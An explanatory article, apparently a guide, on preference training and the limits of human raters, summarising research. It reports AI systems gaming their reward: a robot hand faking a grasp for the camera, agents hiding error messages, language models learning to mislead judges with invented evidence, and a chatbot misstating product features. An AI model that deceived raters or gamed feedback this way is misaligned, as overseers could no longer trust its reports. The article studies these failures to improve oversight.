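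On four-by-four Sudoku grids, only the largest models gained from filtering, even though checking a grid takes far less computation than filling one in. Filtering raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model from 9% to 26%, but made almost no difference for the smaller models in that family. An easy check only helps if the judge can do it, and the small models could not. The same must hold for people, who differ in how well they can read a contract or a medical scan.

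Song and colleagues also had one model check another's answers. A more capable verifier widened the gap, and a more capable generator narrowed it because a better generator's mistakes are harder to detect. When a smaller model checked a larger one, filtering sometimes did not help. In preference training, the agent improves while the raters mostly do not, so a gap measured at the start will probably be wider than the gap at the end.

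### Facts, and models that write better than they judge

The trivia result seems to conflict with a newer study. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on sentences that stated them. Every model learned to recognise the facts before it could recall them. For a while, a model could reliably confirm the cure but not name it. More training usually closed this gap, though the smaller of two Phi-4 models kept it throughout. Training the models further on unrelated facts reopened the gap, because recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly.

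They found a similar pattern in commercial models. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. When shown possible scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and 12% of the incorrect ones. If it filtered its own answers at those rates, 87% of the accepted ones would be right.

That estimate is almost certainly too high. The researchers made up the wrong scores that GPT 5.4 had to reject, whereas Song and colleagues asked each model to judge its own wrong answers, which it already finds plausible. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. As Davidson and colleagues note, "Banana" is easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". A test of how well raters can judge an agent's work should therefore use the agent's own mistakes.

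For some earlier models, judging even seemed harder than doing. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 collections of language tasks, including dialogue, reading comprehension and summarising. The models wrote answers in one test and picked the right answer from a list in another. People took only the picking test. For the writing test, the researchers used answers that other people had already written for those collections. Hired workers judged whether the human and model answers were correct. On 10 of the 13 collections, at least one model did better than people at writing but worse at picking, and on seven, both models did. The difference was largest when the wrong options were subtle. GPT-4 picked the right summary of a news article every time when the wrong options were obviously off topic, but 19% of the time when they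 were carefully made. People were accurate in both cases.

This suggests that a person who wrote as well as GPT-4 would have judged better than it did. A single model can still be better at judging than at writing. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared which qualities of a text mattered most to people and to eight models, on three tasks that included the Reddit summaries. When the models chose between two texts, the best of them ranked those qualities much as people did, with a correlation of 0.82. When the models had to write texts deserving high and low marks, the best correlation was 0.29. In the summarising task, the summaries GPT-4o wrote for high marks were nearly always the longer ones, while people cared most about whether a summary kept the intent and tone of the original.

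All these models are from 2024 or earlier, and the figures have surely changed. But developers who replace human raters with a language model still cannot infer from the quality of its writing that it will judge well.

### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, who had been sceptical of human feedback in the 2021 discussion of sandwiching, disputes that judging is inherently easier than doing. In his post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he traces the intuition to people who have spent a lot of time on problems in NP. But NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so those problems can't show that checking is easier in general.

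His counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning one that finishes instead of running forever. This is easy, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

Several readers objected that this compares an easy instance of one task with the hardest instances of the other. One compared ordering a program that halts to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile of 6.0000001 inches would be very hard to measure, but the customer can ask for a taller one, and can likewise refuse any program that doesn't obviously halt. Another reader argued that the producer should have to supply a proof with the program, just as one can ask for an explanation with a yes-or-no answer, and that the customer can send back any proof that is too hard to follow.

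Wentworth replied that the difficulty comes from adversaries and from requirements that have to hold in every case. Reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. Writing secure software is easier than establishing that someone else's software is secure. His critic answered that a fair chance of catching a problem is enough for delegation to work, and that a security hole is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out. Jan Leike makes the same point about bugs in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, and this is why AI models are trained to write critiques. A third participant objected that an assistant that finds problems still can't show that none are left.

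That last worry seems the strongest part of Wentworth's case. Some tasks require the presence of something, such as a working website or the factors of a number, and the producer can point to it. Others require an absence, such as no security holes, no errors, or no hidden message in a plan. One reader observed that seeing a plan doesn't make it easy to confirm that it hides nothing, even when that is true. An explanation that settled the matter would again be like the long list of failed divisions. Wei's example includes both kinds of requirement, since anyone can see that a website works, but few people can tell whether it is secure.

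Wentworth took the argument further in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), where he contrasts his outlook with that of Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on preference training. He writes that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually find it worse than it should be in ways he hadn't noticed when he bought it. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. He expects work delegated to AI systems to have similar unnoticed faults. He also argues that most practical questions are not in NP. For example, nobody can write a test that a refrigerator passes only if it is the best one for a particular buyer's long-term interests.

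One reply was that choosing a refrigerator isn't a formal problem, so complexity theory isn't evidence either way. A flawed refrigerator also shows only that judging is hard, not that it is harder than doing. Wentworth could miss many faults when inspecting a refrigerator and still end up with a better one than if he had tried to build it. The faults are evidence against the assumption that judging is easier only if he could more easily have made a better refrigerator himself.

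For preference training, it also matters how hard the task is to judge, even if judging is easier than doing it. An agent trained on Wentworth's purchases would learn to make refrigerators with well-hidden faults. It would be much better at making refrigerators than he is, but he still wouldn't get the one he wanted. An agent can surpass its raters on such a task long before it does the task well. Leike and colleagues claimed only that judging is easier for "many tasks", and the exchange doesn't refute that, but it does show that the claim needs to be checked for each new task.

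### How to measure the gap on a particular task

A developer can measure the gap before any training, using people in place of the verifier in the definition of Song and colleagues:

1. Collect a few hundred examples of the task for which the right answer is known, either from a later outcome or from experts with far more time than the raters will have.
2. Ask the raters to do a random half of the examples themselves, and record how often they succeed. This is their performance.
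3. For the other half, show the same raters the agent's own attempts, without revealing which are right. Record what share of the right attempts they accept, and what share of the wrong ones.
4. Put these two shares and the agent's success rate into the formula for accepted answers, and subtract the agent's success rate from the result.
5. Repeat the third and fourth steps during training, as the agent improves.

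Suppose the agent succeeds 40% of the time at the start, and the raters accept 85% of its right attempts and 20% of its wrong ones. About 74% of accepted attempts are then right, 34 percentage points more than among all attempts. Later the agent succeeds 70% of the time, but its remaining mistakes are subtler and the raters accept half of them. About 80% of accepted attempts are now right, only 10 points more than among all attempts, so the raters can still teach the agent something, but much less than before.

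Most of the effort should go into measuring the share of wrong attempts that raters accept, because this rate matters a lot and is hard to estimate from small samples. Given 20 wrong attempts, a rater with a true rate of 10% will accept about two and a rater with a true rate of 1% will usually accept none, a difference too small to rely on. Even a rater who accepts none out of 100 could have a true rate of up to about 3%.

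A developer should also compare the raters with a judge who makes no effort. If 90% of the attempts are right, someone who accepts everything is right 90% of the time. For that reason, Davidson and colleagues subtract the score of this no-effort strategy from their measure of judging.

When raters choose between a right attempt and a wrong one, guessing alone gets half of the pairs right, so their success rate at choosing can't be compared directly with their success rate at doing the task. A rater who can solve 30% of the problems and guesses on the rest will choose correctly about 65% of the time (30% plus half of the remaining 70%). If such raters score 65% in the test, they are recognising only the answers they could have found themselves, and they would have to score higher for judging to be easier than doing.

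## Check whether raters can see the outcome

Outcome visibility means that raters can tell from what they see whether the agent did the task. Without it, a rater who knows exactly what success looks like can still approve a failure, because the rater can't see the evidence of failure. This can happen even when judging the task is far easier than doing it.

In 2017 OpenAI was training a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, with raters watching on video. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only seemed to be holding the ball. Anyone can tell whether a hand is holding a ball, but the raters could see it from only one camera angle. OpenAI fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

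Raters also miss outcomes that happen later or elsewhere. For example, a shopper might rate a chatbot's advice on buying a television before the television arrives. A programmer might approve a script that does its job but also deletes a file in a folder nobody checked.

Suppose a developer is choosing between two policies, or ways for an agent to behave. Policy A succeeds more often than Policy B, and its failures are visible. Three quarters of Policy B's failures look like successes.

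| Share of attempts | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 60% | 40% |
| Failures that look like successes | 0% | 45% |
| Visible failures | 40% | 15% |
| Approved by raters | 60% | 85% |

A rater then compares one attempt from each. In 34% of such pairs, B's attempt looks successful and A's visibly fails (0.85 × 0.40). The reverse happens in 9% (0.60 × 0.15), and the rest are ties because both attempts look successful or both visibly fail. B therefore wins 79% of the pairs that aren't ties (34 of every 43). If raters could see the real outcomes, A would win 69% of the pairs that aren't ties.

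Training on these comparisons favours B, and more careful raters wouldn't change that, because they would be looking at the same pictures. B gets more approval than A whenever more than a third of its failures look like successes. Trial and error can produce B without anyone designing it to deceive.

### What an agent learns from a partial view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the general case. In their model, an attempt *s* has a true value *G*(*s*), but the rater sees only an observation *o* of it, such as a log or a video. The rater then forms a belief *B*(*s* | *o*), the probability of each possible attempt given that observation, and values the observation at the average

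$$G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

The rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with these averages replacing the true scores. Ordinary preference training assumes that raters saw everything, so the reward model learns *G*<sub>obs</sub>, and the agent learns to make its attempts look as good as possible.

Lang and colleagues define two failures, both relative to the truly best policy. In deceptive inflation, the agent looks better to raters than the best policy would, and they overestimate its performance by more. In overjustification, the agent gives up some real performance so that raters underestimate it less. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser on last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

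They proved that if the policy that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, then the first must show at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that a given attempt always produces the same observation. It covers direct preference optimisation as well as training with a reward model.

In the paper's examples, an assistant installs software while the rater reads only the log. The assistant can discard any error messages, so a blank log means either that the installation failed or that the assistant never tried it. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not error messages are discarded.

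Suppose a failed installation is worth −5, a failed installation with the error hidden is worth −6 because nobody knows to fix it, and not trying is worth 0. If a rater thinks a blank log has a 20% chance of hiding a failure and otherwise means the assistant didn't try, the rater values it at −1.2. A log that shows an error gets −5, so the assistant learns to hide its errors. Hiding an error lowers the rating only when the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above five sixths, or about 83%.

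Too much suspicion causes the other failure. In another example, a successful installation prints no message by default. A rater who assumes this silence means the assistant skipped the installation will push it to print long logs that the rater would rather not read.

### Correcting for what raters believe

A developer who knew what raters believed could fit the reward model to those beliefs instead of assuming that raters saw everything. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes recovers the true values. The choices reveal only the rater's average for each observation, so the values are recoverable, up to a constant, exactly when no other possible set of values gives the same averages. In their notation, the condition is

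$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma = \{0\}$$

Here im Γ contains all the values that some reward function could produce, and ker **B** contains all the changes to those values that leave the rater's averages unchanged.

The condition fails in the example with hidden errors. Suppose a rater who sees a successful installation thinks it equally likely that the assistant was or wasn't discarding errors. The rater would make the same choices whether both kinds of success are worth 10, or success is worth 20 with errors discarded and 0 without, because the average is 10 either way. If the true values are 10 and 10, an agent trained on 20 and 0 would discard errors every time. The condition holds in the example with long logs, and the rater's choices contain enough information.

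Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated rater in four versions of the two examples. Ordinary preference training missed the best policy in all four. Training that took the rater's beliefs into account found it in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck because their theory had predicted that ambiguity would remain. They also proved that if the condition holds, small errors about a rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered values.

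*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a rater's belief as a short list of features, such as whether the hand is holding the ball, because real raters don't hold a probability for every possible sequence of events and nobody could write all those probabilities down. The developer then treats the rater's feedback as a judgment of what the rater believed had happened. If a rater approves the robot-hand video and the developer knows the rater thought the hand had grasped the ball, the approval is evidence that grasping is good, and the developer can reward real grasps.

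An agent trained this way could surpass its raters' judgement, since it would learn the right lesson from a video they had misjudged. But if raters always believe that two features occur together when one can actually occur without the other, their feedback can't show which one they care about. The developer also has to find out what the raters believed. Lang and Forré suggest adapting large pretrained models to estimate this, but their paper is theoretical and they haven't tested the idea.

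### Approval that rises without correctness

The software examples used a formula in place of a human rater. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on two tasks and had people judge the answers the models gave before and after training to 250 questions from each task.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

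| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general-purpose reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. Wen and colleagues measured false acceptance only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. The judges didn't become lazier either, since they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

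The programming figures imply that an approved answer is less trustworthy after training. If a model is right half the time and people accept 90% of its working programs, the formula for accepted answers puts the share of accepted programs that work at 75% before training and 65% after.

The judges had the full passage and could run the code, so in principle nothing was hidden. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is more than most people can read carefully in three minutes, so the time limit hid errors as the badly placed camera had. After training, the reading model's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. The programming model's code was tangled, so the judges relied more on their own few tests, which its faulty programs tended to pass. One such program passed every test a judge wrote but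 only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the benchmark's tests, but the judge's first test showed that it was faulty.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models did become more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the training signal was the cause, since the same method worked when the signal was right.

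However, the programming signal came from tests rather than from people, because the researchers had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark because they had noticed that people mostly wrote simple tests. This signal matched human verdicts almost as closely as two people's verdicts matched each other (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63). The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters, and larger ones might have had more room to improve at the task itself.

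### Showing raters what happened later

If raters judge too early, they could wait until they see the outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) tested this with a shopping chatbot that is given a table of three products and their features. The customer can't see the features and has to ask. A customer who wants a television with 8K resolution may be delighted when the chatbot says one has it, and find out only after buying it that it doesn't.

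The researchers trained some chatbots on ratings given right after the conversation. They trained others using what they call hindsight simulation, where a language model simulated what the customer would do next and how it would turn out before the rating was given. In both cases, another language model played the customer and supplied 10,000 comparisons for each task.

The true utility of buying nothing is 0, and that of buying a product without the required feature is −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1. With immediate ratings, one chatbot reached a satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. With hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18.

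Then 200 people used chatbots trained in each way:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Right after the conversation, people could hardly tell the chatbots apart. A developer who collected ratings only then would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

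The simulated outcomes don't have to be very accurate. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulating model with the chatbot's own small one, utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. Their explanation is that errors in the simulation don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't gain by making them worse. This holds only if the simulator doesn't take the chatbot's claims as fact.

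How long to wait depends on when the consequences arrive. Liang and colleagues analyse a case in which each step counts for a fixed fraction γ of the one before. After *N* steps of hindsight, what raters haven't seen can make up at most γ<sup>*N*+1</sup> of the possible range of outcomes. If γ is 0.9, this limit is 31% after 10 steps and 4% after 30. The bound doesn't help when the most important consequence comes at the end and matters as much as everything before it.

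This shop was also easy to simulate, since the outcome depended on whether a product had a listed feature. The consequences of medical or legal advice are much harder to predict, and raters won't see a harm that the simulator misses.

### Raters guess at what they cannot see

People don't simply ignore what happens after a clip ends. The usual formula for preference training assumes that they do, because it adds up the rewards inside each clip and nothing else. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that raters instead judge how far each clip departs from the best possible play, which they call regret. When actions have predictable results,

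$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{rewards in the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

*V*\* is the total reward that perfect play would collect from that point on.

In one of their examples, a clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash. In a second clip, a car that starts close to a wall escapes with a scrape. Suppose a crash costs 50 points and a scrape costs 1. The rewards inside the clips are 0 for the first car and −1 for the second, so the usual formula predicts that raters prefer the first clip. Regret instead measures how far each car falls short of the best score it could have got. The first car could have scored 0 when its clip began, but by the end a crash is unavoidable and the best it can get is −50, so its regret is 50. The second car could do no better than the −1 it got, so its regret is 0. Regret therefore favours the second clip, which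 most people would surely prefer.

Knox and colleagues checked this with 50 people and a simple delivery game, in which a van has to reach its destination without hitting a sheep. Over 1,812 comparisons, the average penalty for wrong predictions was 0.57 with the regret model and 0.62 with the usual formula, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These penalties correspond to giving people's actual choices a typical probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively. The improvement is consistent but modest. Agents trained on the regret model reached near-perfect play more often when there were few comparisons, but both methods reached it when there were many.

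So raters partly make up for missing outcomes by predicting them. This helps when they predict well, as most people can when judging whether a car will hit a wall. They have little basis for a prediction when they can't follow what is happening, which the Atari researchers suspected was the case with the short Q*bert clips.

### Whether raters hold the agent to their own level

If raters compare each move with their own idea of the best one, the agent may learn only that idea. According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), a reward model trained on such comparisons learns to score each move by how much worse it is than the best move available, so the best move scores 0 and every other move scores less. An agent with a perfect version of these scores can take the highest-scoring move each time without planning,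 because the raters have already looked ahead.

That analysis assumes that the raters know what perfect play is. The 2022 paper states this assumption and notes that it is less true of raters with little expertise. A chess player who thinks that giving up the queen is always a blunder will mark down a clip with a brilliant queen sacrifice, and an agent trained on such choices will learn to keep its queen. The agent could still play better than this player, but it could not surpass the player's judgement of which moves are good.

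Showing raters the whole game removes much of this limit. If two attempts begin in the same position and both run to the end, *V*\*(start) is the same for both and *V*\*(end) is zero. The comparison then depends only on the rewards each attempt collected, so the rater's theory of good play doesn't affect it. A rater who sees the sacrifice end in checkmate can judge it correctly without understanding why it worked.

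Raters also have beliefs about how capable the agent is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a perfect driver and much worse for a clumsy one, so the right choice depends on how well the car will drive after training.

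One experiment tested how raters' beliefs about an agent's abilities affect its performance, using simulated raters and a small grid with a goal and two cliff squares. An agent that could follow its plan perfectly scored 7.92 points on average when raters assumed it could, but 1.71 when they assumed it would act at random 30% of the time. Raters who underestimate an agent can therefore lower its score even if they understand the task perfectly. Overestimating did less harm here. An agent that acted at random half the time scored −8.45 when raters thought it was perfect and −7.36 when they knew the truth. Accurate beliefs weren't always best, since an agent that acted at random 10% of the time did better with raters who thought it never did.

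To see whether such beliefs affect real people, Dandekar and colleagues showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it crashing. Both groups then chose between faster and more cautious driving in 15 pairs of clips. Those who saw the crash chose caution more often (46 people per group, *p* = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video, and the analysis used only answers people were extremely confident about.

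### What to show raters, and how to test it

Where possible, raters should see complete attempts that start from the same point, along with what happened afterwards. If the real consequences take too long to appear, a simulation is better than nothing, provided that it doesn't rely on the agent's account of its own work. Logs and reports shouldn't rely on that account either. An assistant that manages someone's savings could report that the savings are growing when they are shrinking, a case that Lang and colleagues left out of their analysis. Raters need a record that the agent can't edit, such as the bank's statement.

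Raters have limited time, and an agent can hide a failure in a long record as easily as it can leave it out, so showing raters everything doesn't solve the problem. Lang and colleagues mention a compromise in which raters judge most attempts from a partial view and a smaller number from a full view, which takes more effort. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about the agent's known limitations and showing them its current behaviour from time to time to keep their beliefs about it up to date.

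To test a view, a developer can collect failures that ground truth has already confirmed and give them, mixed with successes, to several groups of similar raters. Each group should see the attempts only once and under different conditions. Suppose the results for 100 failures are these:

| What the group gets | Failures accepted |
|---|---|
| Usual view, usual time | 50 |
| Usual view, no time limit | 40 |
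| Full record and later outcome, no time limit | 10 |

More time would prevent 10 of the 50 mistakes, and a fuller view would prevent another 30. The last 10 are errors of judgement that no amount of time or change of view would prevent. If the second group had accepted only 12 failures, the developer should give raters more time and keep the view as it is.

The failures used in this check should come from the current agent, as they should when measuring the evaluation-generation gap. Automatic detectors may not catch the failures that raters miss. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the model Wen and colleagues had trained. So the developer still has to compare approval with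 correctness during training, and if only approval rises, the raters need to see more before they supply more comparisons.

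## Check how often success gives a signal

Even when raters judge well and can see the outcome, a comparison separates success from failure only if the pair contains one of each. When success is rare, almost every pair shows two failures.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the first succeeds and the second fails is *p*(1 − *p*), and the reverse is equally likely, so

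$$P(\text{one success and one failure}) = 2p(1-p)$$

The table gives this chance for a pair, and the chance that a group of eight attempts contains at least one success and one failure.

| Success rate | Mixed pair | Mixed group of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99% |
| 20% | 32% | 83% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 34% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 comparisons for each Atari game. At a 1% success rate, only about 109 of those would pair a success with a failure. In nearly all the rest, raters would see two failures. They might rate the two as equal or pick the tidier one. If they picked the tidier one, the reward model would mostly learn which failures look tidy.

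Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, usually learn from several attempts at once. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts a problem several times and a program marks each answer right or wrong. Training then pushes the model towards the right answers and away from the wrong ones, but a group whose answers are all right or all wrong has no effect. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the chance of such a group as *p*<sup>*G*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*G*</sup>, where *p* is the model's success rate on the problem and *G* is the number of attempts. From the success rates recorded for 215,608 maths problems, Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would teach the model nothing.

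They also proved that the size of the push is proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

when *k* of the *G* answers are right. Four right answers out of eight give 0.5, and a single right answer gives 0.33, so one lucky success still moves the model two thirds as far as an even split. That makes learning from rare successes noisy as well as slow. As *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out, the model's whole idea of what to do more of then comes from one attempt, which will contain accidents as well as whatever made it succeed.

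An average success rate can hide a lack of signal. If an agent always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half, its average is 50%, but attempts at the same task never differ in outcome. Tasks also stop giving a signal once the agent improves enough to solve them every time. For this reason, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, recommends tracking from the first step the share of groups in which all attempts at a task succeed or all fail. This share is also worth recording for human comparisons, with the success rate estimated separately for each task.

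### Getting the first successes

Demonstrations help in two ways. An agent that first imitates them starts with a higher success rate, though it also starts with the demonstrator's habits. A developer can also pair a demonstration with one of the agent's failures, which makes an informative comparison even if the agent has never succeeded. Ibarz and colleagues did both in their Atari work.

A stronger starting model raises the success rate without any change to the feedback. Raising the rate from 0.1% to 5% makes pairs with one success and one failure almost fifty times as common.

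Where nobody can demonstrate the task and no stronger model exists, the agent can practise on easier versions. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this on a puzzle that their small language model never solved. The model had to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped network, with ten branches of ten points each, to a given tip. Ordinary training on right and wrong answers failed, as expected. So did three methods meant for hard problems, two that scored individual steps and one that encouraged varied attempts. All four worked on a smaller puzzle that the model could already solve about 20% of the time.

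The researchers then made half of the training puzzles easier, with five branches of five points, and the model learned to solve the hard ones too. Two other kinds of easy puzzle taught the model habits that didn't work on the hard ones. With two branches of five points, it learned to try two branches and then commit to an answer. With five branches of two points, it learned to look the answer up in the list of connections. An easier task has to require the same skill as the hard one, in this case searching a branch and going back if it is the wrong one.

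It is more surprising that the step scores failed, since partial credit seems the obvious remedy. Both methods scored a step by whether it changed the chance of reaching the right answer, and estimated that chance by having a model finish the puzzle from that point many times. Since the model never finished correctly, every step got the same score. Prakash and Buvanesh then had a better model finish the puzzles, which could solve about 65% of the hard ones. Around half the steps now received a useful score, but the model being trained still solved nothing and often ended up repeating the same characters. They suspect that the two models worked too differently for scores based on one model's chances of success to help train the other. They tested only one type of puzzle and one model with 1.5 billion parameters, so other kinds of partial credit may well do better.

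Human raters can give partial credit even when every attempt fails, because they can see that one attempt got further than another. In Enduro, for example, they preferred clips in which the car was catching up with the traffic. But the agent may learn to make progress without ever finishing the task.

### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Reward shaping means rewarding progress towards success as well as success itself. Careless shaping can change which behaviour earns the agent the most reward. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to reach a goal, rewarding it for riding towards the goal but not penalising it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

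Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example of how rewarding progress can go wrong. A cyclist loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If a developer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, moving forward earns a net 2 points and moving back still loses 1. The cyclist therefore gains 1 point each time they go forward and back, and repeating this for long enough earns more than the goal is worth.

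Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this. The developer gives each situation *s* a potential Φ(*s*), a number for how promising it is. The bonus for moving from *s* to *s*′ is then

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the weight that the agent gives to each step relative to the one before. In the example γ is 1, and the potential rises by 3 with each move towards the goal. Going forward now earns 2 points (−1 + 3) and going back costs 4 (−1 − 3). The loop loses 2 points, exactly as it would without any bonus.

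This is because the intermediate potentials cancel. With γ at 1, an agent that goes from A to B to C receives bonuses of Φ(B) − Φ(A) and Φ(C) − Φ(B), which add up to Φ(C) − Φ(A). The total depends only on where the attempt starts and ends. If every attempt ends at the same potential, all attempts from the same start get the same total bonus, so the bonus can't make a worse attempt score higher overall than a better one.

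Ng and colleagues proved that such a bonus doesn't change which policies are best, and that nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal. They also proved that no other form of bonus guarantees this for every task.

The guarantee doesn't cover how fast the agent learns. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for a learner that keeps a running estimate of how good each action is, the bonus has the same effect as changing its initial estimates. The bonus can therefore speed up or slow down learning, depending on how good the potentials are. The ideal potential for each situation is the total reward that perfect play would collect from there, because the agent could then pick the best move without looking ahead, but knowing those totals would mean having already solved the task.

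Raters don't follow this formula when they choose between clips, which helps explain the reward pits in Montezuma's Revenge. To check a reward model against the formula, researchers can find recorded attempts in which the agent leaves a situation and later returns to it having achieved nothing, then add up the model's rewards for the round trip. If the total is positive, an agent will probably find that loop.

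### Feedback on steps and feedback on results

Dense feedback makes learning possible when success is rare, but it can limit the agent to methods the rater recognises, while feedback on results leaves the agent free to find others.

The best-known example is move 37 of the second game that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Leike and colleagues call it "a move that no human would have recommended", and it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. AlphaGo first learned to imitate human players, then improved by playing against itself, with wins and losses as the reward. If Go experts had scored each move instead, they would presumably have given move 37 a low score, like the queen sacrifice in the chess example.

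Shaping theory offers a partial solution. Suppose an expert rates positions instead of moves, and the program receives the change in that rating as a bonus on top of the reward for winning. If the rating falls from 60 to 40 after the strange move, the program loses 20 points. If the rating later climbs to 70 as the move's purpose becomes clear, the program gains 30. Over a whole game the expert's ratings cancel out and only the win counts, which guarantees that the best strategy stays the same. It doesn't guarantee that the program will find that strategy in a limited number of games, so the program might still stop playing the move before learning that it wins. The guarantee also doesn't apply if the expert's ratings replace the reward for winning.

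Researchers have tested the trade-off mainly in mathematics, because a program can check the final answer (outcome supervision) while people check the working (process supervision). *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on school word problems with a 70-billion-parameter model. Some versions learned only from whether their final answers were right, while others imitated worked solutions written by people. In some tests, a reward model also helped choose among the model's 96 attempts at each problem. The reward model had learned either from final answers or from people's marks showing the first serious mistake in a solution.

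| What the model learned from | Reward model used to choose | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | None | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | None | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | Trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions | Trained on people's marks | 14.1% | 3.5% |

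Feedback on answers alone was nearly as good at producing right answers and required much less writing, since an answer takes a few characters and a worked solution takes hundreds. But it led to more faulty reasoning. In one case, the model reached the right number of face masks using the statement that "there are 2 days in a day". The figures for faulty reasoning are rough because the annotators often disagreed. Counting only the mistakes that both annotators marked would lower the 19.8% to 7.9%.

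Uesato and colleagues also found that a reward model trained only on final answers agreed better with people's marks for each step (85%) than with the labels it had learned from (77%). They think this is because correct steps were easier to recognise than correct answers. Sparse feedback can therefore produce a fairly dense signal, though they warn that this may be specific to maths, where bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer. They give computer chip layout as an example of a task that favours feedback on results, because engineers can measure a finished chip's area and power use, whereas judging each design step takes expert knowledge.

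Six months later, step-by-step feedback outperformed final-answer feedback more clearly on harder problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition-style problems. The researchers trained a reward model on these marks and used it to pick the best of many solutions from a version of GPT-4. Its picks were right on 78.2% of the test problems. On 234 recent exam questions in maths and science, its picks were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers.

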